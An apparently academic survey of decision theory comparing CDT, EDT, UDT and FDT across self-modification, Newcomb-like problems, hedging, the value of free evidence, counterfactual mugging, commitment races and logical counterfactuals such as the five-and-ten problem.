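| Distant duplicate, never in contact | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Termite letter read later | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Termite letter read earlier | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |

In these examples, self-modification ends all disagreement about problems that begin after the rewrite but doesn't change the disagreement about earlier ones. How much disagreement remains in practice depends on the agent's history and what it cares about. If nobody kept a copy of the agent's old code and it cares only about its surroundings, it may rarely face a problem that began before the rewrite. If it cares about what happens everywhere in a very large universe, the choices of distant duplicates could matter to it all the time.

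### Why there are several places to stop

Self-improvement would still lead to a single decision theory if there were only one that an agent using it would not want to replace. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove in *Understanding Trust* that an agent using UDT 1.1, a version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at once, would not want to replace it.

In their proof, Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's success depends only on how the agent behaves. For any policy that includes rewriting oneself, there is another with the same outward behavior, in which the agent does what its rewritten version would have done, but without the rewriting. The two policies are equally good, so an agent that has already chosen the best policy can't gain by rewriting itself.

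CDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem. An earlier version of UDT, which chooses one act at a time, can also fail it. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and it forgets the first press before making the second. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red too, so it would gain by becoming an agent that chooses both presses together.

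UDT 1.1 passes the test, but other decision theories could too. Demski and colleagues value a policy by the utility the agent would expect if it learned that it had that policy, which is close to how EDT values an act. A similar proof would work for an agent that valued policies by their causal effects from a fixed moment, as Son-of-CDT does. A Son-of-CDT agent expects to lose $1,000 if it switches to FDT because of a scan that happened before it existed. An FDT agent expects to lose $979,000 if it makes the opposite switch. Each agent can fully understand the other's calculation and still keep its own theory.

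MacDermott and colleagues sort decision theories into six along two axes. A theory can be evidential, causal or functional. It can also be updateful or updateless, depending on whether the agent takes its observations into account before evaluating its options. Self-modification tends to make an agent more updateless, but it doesn't give a causal agent a reason to become evidential or functional.

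*Smoking Lesion Steelman* uses the names "updateless CDT" and "updateless EDT" for the policies that CDT and EDT agents would choose at the start of their existence. It presents a version of the smoking lesion problem and argues that CDT solves it correctly but updateless EDT does not. So even if an agent rewrites itself as early as possible, the result may depend on its original theory.

When an agent rewrites itself also matters. Suppose two CDT agents have the same goals and knowledge, but one rewrites itself at noon and the other at six. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans both at three, the first will take one box and the second will take both, and neither will see a reason to change.

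The agents' surroundings can also affect what they turn themselves into. If someone paid a large sum to every program whose name began with A, a CDT agent might well rename itself. The fairness assumption rules such people out, but a real agent might meet them, or might meet rivals who are also hurrying to commit first. Nobody could say exactly what Son-of-CDT would be like without knowing whom it expected to deal with.

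### Acting on a theory one probably rejects

An agent that isn't sure which decision theory is correct could reach the same behaviour as its opponents without rewriting anything. In 2016 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed working out how good each option is according to each theory, and weighting the results by one's credence in the theory, meaning how probable one thinks it is that the theory is correct. Take someone with 10% credence in EDT and 90% in CDT, who treats a dollar as worth the same on both:

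Gain from taking one box if EDT is correct: 0.1 × $979,000 = $97,900

Loss from taking one box if CDT is correct: 0.9 × $1,000 = $900

She should take one box, although she thinks doing so is probably a mistake. Kment's rule uses a similar calculation, but the weight is a degree of belief in determinism.

Hedging of this kind leads people with very different credences to make nearly the same choices in Newcomb's problem. A person with 10% credence in EDT takes one box if the predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time, and a person with 90% credence does so above about 50.06%. They would choose differently only if the predictor's accuracy fell between those figures, although they might never agree about which decision theory is right.

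In *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues defend hedging partly by appealing to intuitions about stakes. In one case, the visible box contains a stick of gum, and the hidden box contains a million doses of a life-saving cure if the predictor expected the chooser to take only that box. The choice matters much more if EDT is correct, and it seems right to leave the gum. In another case, the visible box contains a million doses, and the hidden box contains either a million doses and some gum or nothing. Here it seems right to take both boxes. Hedging explains both intuitions, but neither theory does on its own, because EDT recommends taking one box in each case and CDT recommends taking two. MacAskill and colleagues also mention their own study, in which people were more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher for EDT.

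Another of their arguments bears on whether learning leads to agreement. Suppose a book arrives from the year 10,000 with a completely convincing account of the correct decision theory. It costs $5 to read, and the chooser will forget its contents as soon as she has decided. The visible box holds one dose of the cure, and the hidden box holds ten if the predictor expected her to take only the hidden box. Refusing to spend $5 seems reckless. But according to EDT, reading the book and then taking one box is worse than simply taking one box, and according to CDT, reading it and then taking both is worse than simply taking both. The chooser has a reason to buy the book only if she gives weight to her own uncertainty about decision theory, so an agent certain of its theory wouldn't pay even $5 to find out whether the theory was wrong.

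Hedging has its own problems, which MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge. Someone unsure about decision theories should presumably also be unsure how to weigh them against each other, including whether to simply follow the one she finds most probable. Presumably she should then also be unsure how to weigh the ways of weighing them, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues assume that this regress has a solution but don't claim to have found it. Anti-realists about decision theory face a more basic difficulty, because if no theory is correct, it isn't clear what a 10% credence in EDT is a credence in.

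### The evidentialist's wager

Hedging may favour EDT for altruists even if they are almost certain of CDT. But in the case with one visible dose and ten possible hidden ones, an altruist with only 1% credence in EDT should take both boxes if the predictor is right 99% of the time. By EDT, taking one box is better by 8.8 lives, and by CDT, taking both is better by one life. Weighted by credence, the advantage is 0.088 lives for one box and 0.99 for both.

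This leaves out everyone else who faces a similar choice. If the chooser takes one box, that is evidence that people who think as she does will too, and an altruist cares about the lives saved by their choices. EDT counts those lives, but CDT doesn't, because her choice has no effect on what the others choose. Taking one box becomes the better choice once counting these people multiplies the stakes for EDT by more than 11.25. If her taking one box makes it only 1% more likely that each of them does the same, about 1,025 people are enough. MacAskill and colleagues consider this number conservative, since Bostrom has estimated that Earth alone could sustain 10 million billion future lives. They conclude that an altruist who is unsure between the theories should typically act on EDT, and they make the same argument for FDT.

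Some people might be disposed to do the opposite of whatever she does. If they exactly balanced the people who choose as she does, the two groups' choices would cancel out and CDT would decide the matter, but that would be a remarkable coincidence. If they outnumbered the people who choose as she does, EDT would also recommend taking both boxes. She would then do what CDT recommends, but mainly because of the evidence her choice gives about other people.

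### What a common scale assumes

The wager requires comparing a life that counts according to EDT with a life that counts according to CDT. MacAskill and colleagues give both the same value. On their view, people use a decision theory to decide how to act on their values, not what to value. An altruist who thinks that every life matters equally can keep that view when she considers a different decision theory. This sounds reasonable, and it fits Joyce's claim that the two theories share an account of valuing.

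One objection is that the comparison unfairly favours EDT. A similar problem arises for someone unsure whether to maximise total or average welfare. She might assume that the two views agree about how much is at stake in a world with only one person. In a world of a billion people, giving everyone one more unit of welfare would then matter a billion times as much on the total view as on the average view, so the average view would hardly ever affect what she did.

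MacAskill and colleagues reply that on their scale the stakes can also be higher for CDT. In one such case, a chooser has an evil twin who always makes the same choice as she does, in a game with half the stakes, and gives his winnings to a cause that undoes the good her winnings do. CDT still favors taking two boxes by $10,000, but the twin's choice halves EDT's margin for taking one box from $9,600 to $4,800. They admit that such cases are rare.

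The evil twin case shows that their scale doesn't guarantee a win for EDT, but that doesn't make the scale correct. Two people can agree about what a life is worth and still disagree about how much weight to give a life that an act only indicates will be saved, compared with one that the act saves. For the person with 10% credence in EDT, taking both of Newcomb's boxes comes out ahead if a dollar on CDT counts for 109 times as much as a dollar on EDT. She could also treat the gap between the best and worst options as equally large on each theory, in which case CDT would win by 0.9 to 0.1. That scale ignores the stakes, so it can't explain the intuitions about the gum, but rejecting it for that reason is a judgement about how to weigh reasons. In 1993 Nozick proposed weights that measured the force of causal and evidential reasons instead of anyone's confidence in a theory. People who chose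 different weights of that kind would again have an evaluative disagreement.

The exchange rate might not matter in an infinite universe, where infinitely many people would be making the same choice. MacAskill and colleagues consider a rule that compares options by their expected value in larger and larger regions around the chooser. As the region expands, EDT's stakes grow without limit while CDT's stay the same, so EDT determines the choice at any finite exchange rate. But the rule conflicts with the principle that one world is better than another if both contain the same people, some of them are better off in the first, and nobody is worse off. Choosing between them is another question about values.

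Even with an agreed scale, hedging affects only agents that are unsure. If a CDT agent gives EDT zero credence, the wager multiplies EDT's stakes by zero, however many people are involved. Further reasoning could make an agent certain, and if it settled on CDT, it would go back to taking both boxes.

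## When learning more conflicts with keeping to an earlier plan

An agent that is certain of its decision theory won't pay $5 for a book that could prove the theory wrong, but it should still accept free knowledge. The hope that CDT and EDT agents will come to agree by learning depends on each agent wanting the facts that would change its choice. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses, and so has no reason to refuse it. Those assumptions fail in some Newcomb-like problems, and CDT and EDT agents then disagree about whether to look.

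### Why free evidence usually helps

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of Good's argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson. The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose an observation could have several results, each written *e*, and let *K* stand for each way the world might be. For any act *a*, let

g(e, a) = Σ P(K and e) × U(K and a)

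where the sum runs over every *K*. This is the part of the act's expected utility that comes from cases in which the result is *e*. The agent can choose now or look first:

Choosing now: maxₐ Σₑ g(e, a)

Looking first: Σₑ maxₐ g(e, a)

An agent that looks before choosing can pick the best act for each possible result, instead of one act for all of them. Looking can't lower the agent's expected utility, because the agent could still pick the same act whatever the result. It raises expected utility if there is some chance that the result will change which act the agent picks.

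Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate the theorem with a bet that wins or loses $1 on a horse. Suppose the horse has an even chance, so that betting and not betting are both worth nothing on average. A tipster offers a free forecast. He predicts a win half the time, and the horse wins 70% of those races and 30% of the others. A gambler who listens will bet only after a favourable tip, which is worth

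0.5 × (0.7 × $1 − 0.3 × $1) = $0.20

The tip may still mislead her on the day. Good's theorem is only about what she should expect before she hears it.

Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* lists the proof's assumptions. The agent must expect to draw the right conclusions from the evidence and then choose the best act. Its options must also be the same after looking as before. Skyrms illustrates how this last condition can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, so he can no longer use it.

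For Newcomb-like problems, the most important assumption is that the state of the world doesn't depend on whether the agent becomes informed. The proof uses the same probabilities, P(K and e), in both lines. If people who look tend to be in worse situations than people who don't, the two lines need different probabilities and can no longer be compared in this way.

Free evidence can be unwelcome even without a predictor. In Ahmed and Salow's example, the hand of an unmarked clock can point in any of 60 directions, and a glance only narrows it down to the true position and its two neighbours. Bets on "odd" and "even" cost 60 cents each and pay $1. A person who hasn't looked will buy neither. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so she buys the bet on "even" and loses. She would lose in the same way wherever the hand pointed. Ahmed and Salow argue that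 she may be unable to infer that the hand is at the middle position, because she may not know exactly which three positions her glance has left open. They claim only that the theorem fails if eyesight works like this.

Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem also doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, at least on the plausible existing theories of how such agents should choose. A CDT agent that used several sets of probabilities to protect itself from the box seller could therefore no longer rely on the theorem to show that free evidence is always worth having.

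### A free look into the opaque box

Suppose someone offers the chooser in Newcomb's problem a free look into the opaque box. The predictor has foreseen what each person will finally take, and he is right 99% of the time about people who look as well as people who don't. Skyrms uses such an offer to show that Good's theorem fails for EDT. After looking, an EDT agent will take both boxes whatever it has seen. It knows this beforehand, and it knows that the predictor has very probably foreseen it too:

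Look, then take both boxes: $11,000

Don't look, and take one box: $990,000

So the agent turns down the offer. In a version by Isaacs and Levinstein, the experimenters will reveal the contents unless the chooser pays them $1, and EDT recommends paying. With these figures, it would recommend paying up to $979,000.

Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds for ordinary CDT. A CDT agent takes both boxes whether or not it looks, and it thinks that looking has no effect on what is in the box, so it sees no harm in looking and, in this case, no benefit. A UDT agent also looks, but it compares policies. Taking one box whatever it sees is worth $990,000 and always taking both is worth $11,000, so it still takes one box.

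| | Without a look | After a look | Average winnings if it looks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | $11,000 |
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | $11,000 |
| UDT | One box | One box | $990,000 |

The UDT agent's policy costs it $1,000 about once in a hundred times, when the predictor makes a mistake and the agent takes only the box it can see is empty.

Isaacs and Levinstein find EDT's advice less troubling here than in the case of the prisoner who pays to spoil a warning light. The chooser is paying to prevent a later choice that she now expects to regret. If she could bind herself to take one box, she would look for free. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast for a similar reason. But in Skyrms's telling, Ulysses expected the sirens to make him believe something false, whereas the EDT agent expects to learn only the truth, reason correctly from it, and follow EDT.

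This weakens the case for expecting EDT and CDT agents to converge as they learn. Pollock's free gene test, for example, would lead an EDT agent to take both boxes, as a CDT agent does. Suppose that half of all people have the variant that leads to a full box, and that agreeing to take the test is no sign of having it. Taking the test and then both boxes is worth

0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

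If the forecast is 99% accurate for people who haven't taken the test, skipping the test and taking one box has an expected value of $990,000. So the EDT agent refuses the test that would have made it agree with CDT.

Skyrms makes a related point about evidentialists who hope to arrive at two-boxing in Newcomb's problem by taking account of their own deliberation. Their deliberation provides evidence that EDT may advise them not to gather. CDT does recommend using such information, provided that deliberating carries no penalty and eventually leads to a decision.

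### Paying after losing a coin toss

Because UDT ignores what the agent has seen, it gives stranger advice in counterfactual mugging, a problem from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*. An honest predictor who is never wrong tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $10,000, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The game happens only once, and the agent first hears about it after the coin has landed heads, when the predictor asks for the money.

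| | Value before the toss | Value once the agent has seen heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay on heads | 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse on heads | $0 | $0 |

CDT and EDT both recommend refusing, since the $10,000 is no longer available and paying can neither cause nor indicate a better result. UDT recommends paying, because that policy looked better before the toss. The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If he is right with probability R about payers and refusers alike, paying is the better policy when

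R × $5,000 − $50 > (1 − R) × $5,000

which means when R is above 50.5%.

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, compares what happens to a CDT or EDT agent here to a change in its utility function. Before the toss, the agent cares about what happens on both heads and tails, and afterwards it cares about only one of them. Either agent would have committed to paying if given the chance before the toss. Soto treats this conflict between an agent's earlier and later selves as a kind of instability.

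A commenter on Soto's post objected that refusing need not be inconsistent, because an agent that foresees that it will refuse can plan to refuse and then do so. Wei Dai replied that before the toss such an agent would still turn itself into one that pays, if it could. Both are right. Their disagreement, like the one between Eva and her critics, is about whether a good theory has to recommend itself.

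A symmetrical version of the game, which might seem to show that refusing is a mistake, counts against CDT more than it supports ignoring the coin. The predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 every time, and an agent that always refuses gets nothing. But an EDT agent that takes account of having seen heads would pay too, because its payment is evidence that it would have paid on tails.

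### The same bet on a digit of pi

The predictor could use a fact of arithmetic instead of a coin. He asks the agent to name a large number, say a trillion, before it knows what the number is for, so that the predictor can't choose a digit that suits him. If the trillionth digit of pi is even, he asks for $100. If it is odd, he pays $10,000, provided that the agent would have paid had it been even. An agent that doesn't know the digit should give each possibility a probability of one half. The policy of paying then has an expected value of $4,950, as with the coin.

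*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* raises the question of where the probability of one half in this kind of calculation comes from. Before a coin is tossed, either result really could happen, and no later calculation changes what the odds were then. The digit of pi could never have been different, so the one half reflects only the agent's logical uncertainty.

Greater logical competence can therefore change what an updateless agent does. Suppose two UDT agents have the same goals and observations, but only one can work out the digit at once. If the digit is even, the agent that can't work it out pays $100, because the policy of paying still looks good when odd and even are equally likely. The other agent refuses, as a CDT or EDT agent would, because the policy of paying is certain to lose $100 from any standpoint that includes its calculation.

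The order in which an agent calculates and chooses a policy matters as much as its ability to calculate. The stronger calculator will choose to pay regardless of the digit if it settles on a policy before working the digit out, but it will refuse if it works out the digit first. One could tell it to assess its options as though it had never done the calculation, but it is hard to say how much else it should disregard, since it still needs enough arithmetic to see that half of $10,000 is more than half of $100. Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists this among the theory's unsolved problems and notes that the obvious way of extending UDT to logical facts has no clear working version.

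### What an updateless agent can learn

Soto's post describes updateless agents as "scared" of information, which can suggest that they have to avoid learning things. Yudkowsky objected in a comment that an updateless agent should never need to stay ignorant, because it responds to new information in the way its earlier self would have wanted. His one exception was an opponent who punishes the agent merely for having learned something. Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn, and said the image of a frightened agent was meant as an illustration.

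The formal theory supports Yudkowsky on this point. In the version McAllister sets out in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the best policy may well be "press the red button if the light is red and the blue button if it is blue". An agent that follows this policy makes full use of what it sees.

Ahmed and Salow similarly suggest replacing Good's theorem with the principle that an agent should make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so without losing anything. The agent needn't learn the answer. For example, it could program a computer to bet on heads or tails according to what metal the coin contains, without ever finding out which metal that is. It can also ignore the answer, as a UDT agent does when it looks into Newcomb's box and takes one box regardless. The agent therefore only gains options, which can't lower the value of its best one as long as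 nobody penalises it for having them.

The difficulty is finding the best policy. McAllister's version of UDT includes what Dai calls a mathematical intuition, which gives the probability that the world's programs would run in a certain way if the agent followed a certain rule. The theory takes this intuition as given, but a real agent has to improve it by thinking, and may discover a digit of pi or the likely behaviour of an opponent as it does so. The agent needs this reasoning to choose well from its earlier standpoint, but each discovery changes the probabilities it uses to compare policies, so it ends up comparing them from a later standpoint.

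Soto describes the result as a trade-off. An agent that lets a future act depend on some piece of information can respond better in some situations, but others may exploit that dependence. An agent that ignores the information is harder to exploit but may do something foolish. If an agent knew exactly when a digit of pi would be useful, such as in a television quiz, it could calculate the digit then and forget it afterwards, but agents usually don't know such things in advance. Learning everything and deciding afterwards what to use doesn't help either. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, others can still exploit it, and if it doesn't, the agent has given up the benefit of learning.

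Another commenter proposed that an agent accept everything it works out by calculation, but judge its policies from a standpoint before it observed anything. It would pay the mugger who tossed a coin and refuse the one who used pi. The commenter accepted the loss from refusing the bet on pi because such bets seem rare, and because the agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. Soto replied that philosophers have long doubted whether one can sharply separate logical facts from empirical ones, and that negotiations can have the same structure as the bet on pi. The proposal may still be a reasonable compromise, but an agent that adopts it gives up some of the advantage that made UDT attractive.

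### Committing before thinking

Negotiations can resemble the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Suppose the results for one driver are:

| | The other swerves | The other goes straight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swerve | 5 | 0 |
| Go straight | 10 | −100 |

In a game of chicken, a driver who watches the other and then responds as well as possible will never crash. But if the other driver knows she will do this, he can commit to going straight, for example by throwing his steering wheel out of the window, and she will swerve. She would have done better if he had believed that she couldn't see him. Good's theorem doesn't apply, because his choice depends on whether she can see him. Even a CDT agent might pay for a blindfold in her position, since wearing one could affect what the other driver does.

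Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences have a reason to commit themselves as early as possible, before others do. Whether a commitment is early depends more on what each agent knows about the other than on clock time. In a game of Chicken, a driver who works out by thought alone that the other will go straight will swerve, just as if she had seen it happen. Thinking about an opponent can therefore leave an agent worse off, so each side has a reason to commit itself before it has thought very much.

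Suppose a driver believes with probability *q* that the other will give way to a commitment, and with probability 1 − *q* that the other has already committed to going straight. If neither commits, both swerve. With the figures in the table, committing to go straight is worth 10*q* − 100(1 − *q*) and waiting is worth 5*q*, so committing looks better if *q* is above about 95%. If both drivers start out 96% confident that the other will give way, both commit and crash. Each acted sensibly given what he believed, but a little more thought might have changed his mind.

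Kokotajlo worries that advanced AI systems could do something similar. Two systems might each resolve to punish bullies but have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. If they met years later, each would regard the other's reasonable demands as bullying, and neither could back down.

Yudkowsky thinks that only agents who respond foolishly to commitments get caught in such races. Suppose two agents have to divide $10, and one threatens that both will get nothing unless it gets $6. If the other considers $5 fair, it can accept with a probability just under five-sixths. The threatening agent then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so the threat wasn't worth making. This works well if both agents agree on what is fair. But if each sincerely believes that it deserves $6, each will sometimes reject the other's demand as unfair, leaving both with nothing. Dai replied that it was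 unclear how to turn Yudkowsky's answer into a general decision theory, and Yudkowsky agreed that an underlying problem remained unsolved.

More intelligence may not solve the problem of commitment races. Soto compares them to playing Go against a copy of oneself. A stronger player finds it easier to beat a human but no easier to beat the copy. As agents get better at finding ways to cooperate, they also get better at finding ways to take advantage of each other. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) proposed that an agent could avoid simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument and now thinks the proposal might only keep small conflicts between commitments from escalating.

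Soto thinks it unlikely that most superintelligent systems will settle on the same degree of updatelessness, let alone a high one. They might start with different beliefs and commit themselves before learning has made those beliefs converge. But Soto expects almost all deliberation to be safe in practice, and recognises that agents might discover this before they commit to anything drastic. It's unclear which kind of agent would last longer. Highly updateless agents rely heavily on their early beliefs and may suffer disasters, while agents that always respond to new information may lose their resources to bullies.

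### Revising the earlier standpoint

An agent that commits too early may later think of a possibility it had not considered. Suppose Alice is playing chicken against a predictor. She assumes that he will swerve if he foresees that she will go straight, so she commits to going straight. Then she realises that he might be someone who never swerves, and she cannot tell whether he is. If she gives this a probability of 10%, going straight has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. Swerving is worth 0, because either kind of opponent will go straight if he expects her to swerve. She would not have committed if she had thought of this earlier.

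Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, propose that she should drop it. On their view, an agent that thinks of a new possibility should assign probabilities as though it had known of that possibility from the start, then follow the policy that looks best given those probabilities. Ordinary learning gives the agent no reason to make this revision. In counterfactual mugging, for example, the agent had already considered heads, so it still pays after seeing heads.

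The distinction could be expensive for an agent that keeps losing. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) discusses a version of counterfactual mugging in which the predictor makes repeated demands based on a single coin toss. If the terms are the same each time, a policy of making each further payment added $4,950 in expected value before the toss. An agent that values every dollar equally could go on paying until it had nothing left. Under Macé and colleagues' definition, it could reconsider only if something about the situation was new to it, such as the possibility of repeated demands.

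One objection to open-mindedness is that Alice could have prepared for surprises by reserving some probability for the hypothesis that all her specific ideas were wrong. One reply in the discussion under *Open-minded updatelessness* is that this would reduce the risk of a bad commitment, but she would still have to decide what to do when a specific new possibility came to mind. Macé and colleagues also worry that others could exploit an open-minded agent by choosing which possibilities to bring to its attention. An opponent could talk Alice out of her commitment just by mentioning that he might be crazy. Soto adds that open-mindedness doesn't remove the trade-off between learning and commitment, because an agent still has to judge from its present beliefs which commitments are safe.

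It is also unclear what probabilities the agent should assign once it has thought of a new possibility. Reverse Bayesianism holds that the old possibilities should keep their relative probabilities. If an agent gave two hypotheses 75% and 25%, and now gives a new one 20%, the old ones should fall to 60% and 20%. *Awareness revision and belief extension* tries to defend this rule against counterexamples that Anna Mahtani published in 2021. The defense depends on how the agent matches its old hypotheses to its new ones, which the agent has some freedom to choose.

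*How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* (2022) examines the standard arguments for how beliefs should respond to evidence. Those arguments all support the same rules for evidence but several different rules for new possibilities, some of which seem too weak and others too strong. Two open-minded UDT agents could therefore discover the same possibility, revise their starting probabilities differently, and choose different policies, even if they had seen the same evidence and made no logical mistakes.

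## What would have followed if a computation had come out differently

To rank its policies, a UDT agent needs a logical counterfactual for each one, and an FDT agent needs one for each output its decision procedure might return. In either case, all but one of these counterfactuals start from a mathematical falsehood, and nobody has found a generally accepted way to define them. Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists how to define them among UDT's open problems, along with whether any definition would lead to reasonable decisions.

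If sufficiently capable reasoners would all arrive at the same definition of what would have followed if a computation had come out differently, much of the disagreement between CDT and FDT could be factual. But some attempts to define this go wrong because the agent reasons too well.

### Changing a program's output

CDT has a fairly clear method for its own counterfactuals. One draws a graph of causes and effects, cuts the arrows into the agent's act, sets the act to the option being considered, and follows the remaining arrows to the outcome. Soares and Fallenstein tried to do the same with a graph that also shows logical connections, so that changing a program's output changes what every copy of it does. This works if a person draws the graph. For an opponent who copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, the person draws one arrow to the opponent's act from the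 agent's program and another from a source of chance.

An agent would have to build such a graph from a raw description of the world. It would have to notice when its opponent runs the same program in another programming language or in deliberately obscured code, and know how a change in its own output affects programs that merely resemble it. Soares and Fallenstein had no general method for either task.

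The second attempt does not use the graph. It treats the world as a program that computes how well the agent does, and the agent searches for proofs of statements such as "if my program returns *a*, the world program returns *o*". The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Such a proof accounts for every copy of the agent, however hard the copy is to recognize.

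The trouble lies in the word "if". In ordinary logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, whether or not B is true. Take a program that always returns "low", in a world where returning "high" is worth 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. Peano arithmetic proves that the program doesn't return "medium", so it also proves that if the program returned "medium", the outcome would be worth 3. An adviser who relied on such proofs might recommend "medium" as the best option. Soares and Fallenstein wonder what it means to ask what would happen if this program chose "high", and whether a rock with "low" written on it would also count as an agent.

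### Five dollars or ten

The difficulty gets worse when a program reasons about itself. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with the five-and-ten problem. A program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and the code of the world, which simply pays out whichever bill it takes. The program works like this:

1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*".
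2. On finding such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, take the five.
3. Otherwise, take the ten.

If the search is long enough, the program always takes the five, although one would expect the search to fail and the program to take the ten.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose PA can prove that a certain statement would be true if PA could prove it. Löb's theorem says that PA can then prove the statement itself. In symbols, with □P for "PA can prove P":

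If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

This is surprising, because anyone who trusts PA will accept □P → P for every P. The theorem implies that PA can prove this only for statements it can prove anyway. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. If P is a contradiction, □P → P means that PA is consistent, so PA could prove its own consistency only if it were inconsistent.

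The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if PA can prove L, then P". Suppose PA can prove L. Then PA can also prove that it can prove L, and the two together give a proof of P. We assumed that P is true if PA can prove it, so P is true. This shows that if PA can prove L, then P, and that statement is equivalent to L. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves L and therefore P.

In the five-and-ten problem, let P be the statement "if the program takes the five, it gets $5, and if it takes the ten, it gets $0".

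1. Suppose PA can prove P.
2. Given enough time, the program finds the proof. Since 5 is more than 0, it takes the five.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It doesn't take the ten, so the second half of P is true as well, like any conditional whose first part is false.
5. So if PA can prove P, P is true. PA can follow steps 1 to 4, which are only about what two short programs do, so PA proves this.
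6. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove P.
7. The program finds the proof and takes the five.

Every step of what Demski and Garrabrant call a spurious proof is correct, and the program ends up with no false beliefs. The statement "if the program takes the ten, it gets nothing" is true in the logician's sense because the program takes the five. More thinking doesn't help, since a long search is what allows the program to find the proof.

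Checking proofs more carefully does not protect an agent from spurious proofs. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that accepts a proof from outside, checks that it is valid, and then does whatever the proof shows to be best. A malicious supplier can steer this agent with a proof that is valid but spurious.

### Acting against proofs of one's own choice

The program above may look rigged, because it takes the five as soon as it finds a suitable proof. A fairer program would look for any proof of what both bills yield, starting with the shortest, and take the better bill. Demski and Garrabrant agree that this program takes the ten, since it is very easy to prove that each bill yields its face value. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the world is harder to predict. If a more complicated world program paid out the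 same sums, the spurious proof might come first. Limiting the length of the search therefore fixes the problem only in simple worlds.

A related proposal defines logical counterfactuals by proof length. On this proposal, B would follow from A if "if A then B" had a much shorter proof than "if A then not B". *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent for which this fails. The agent has two options. The first yields 10 if Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the second yields 5. The agent takes the first option only if it finds a proof in PA that this option yields 10. Nearly everyone thinks PA is consistent, so the first option would presumably yield 10. Yet there is a short argument that it would yield 0. If the agent took the first option, it would have found a proof that the option yields 10. PA would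 then prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent, and the option would yield 0.

A more successful repair is the "chicken rule", which makes the program immediately take any act it proves it won't take. If PA is consistent, no such proof can exist, because the program would make its conclusion false. In the five-and-ten problem, this blocks step 2. If a proof of P made the program take the five, PA could prove that the program doesn't take the ten, and the rule would make it take the ten. Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* shows that, for a class of simple agents, acting against such proofs is the only way to guarantee the best behaviour.

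The proof-based version of UDT that Soares and Fallenstein describe has this protection built in. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and adopts the first policy it can prove leads to one of them. If it proved that it wouldn't adopt some policy, it would also have proved that the policy leads to the best outcome, so it would adopt that policy. The protection covers only the agent's reasoning about itself, so the agent could still give bad advice to the program that always returns "low".

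The chicken rule prevents the agent from proving what it will do, so that none of its options becomes provably false while it is considering them. It is odd to have to restrict a reasoner this way, and the restriction leaves open what would follow if a computation came out differently.

### Probabilities and experiments

EDT seems to avoid the problem. It values an act by how good the news of that act would be, and an agent that hasn't yet worked out what it will do can treat its own act like any other fact it doesn't know. The agent never has to suppose that arithmetic is different. But it does have to remain unsure what it will do, because EDT doesn't define a value for an act that the agent is certain it won't do. Demski and Garrabrant add that in standard Bayesian theory an agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth. Such an agent would know its own act as soon as it knew its source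 code and inputs.

People often reply that no real machine can be certain of what it will do, because its hardware might fail. The chance of failure makes the probabilities well defined but not sensible. Suppose an agent nearly always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to end badly, because it would be malfunctioning. If this is its only reason for turning left, it may be passing up the better road. Soares and Fallenstein note that under EDT, such an agent values its options by what could cause it to choose them.

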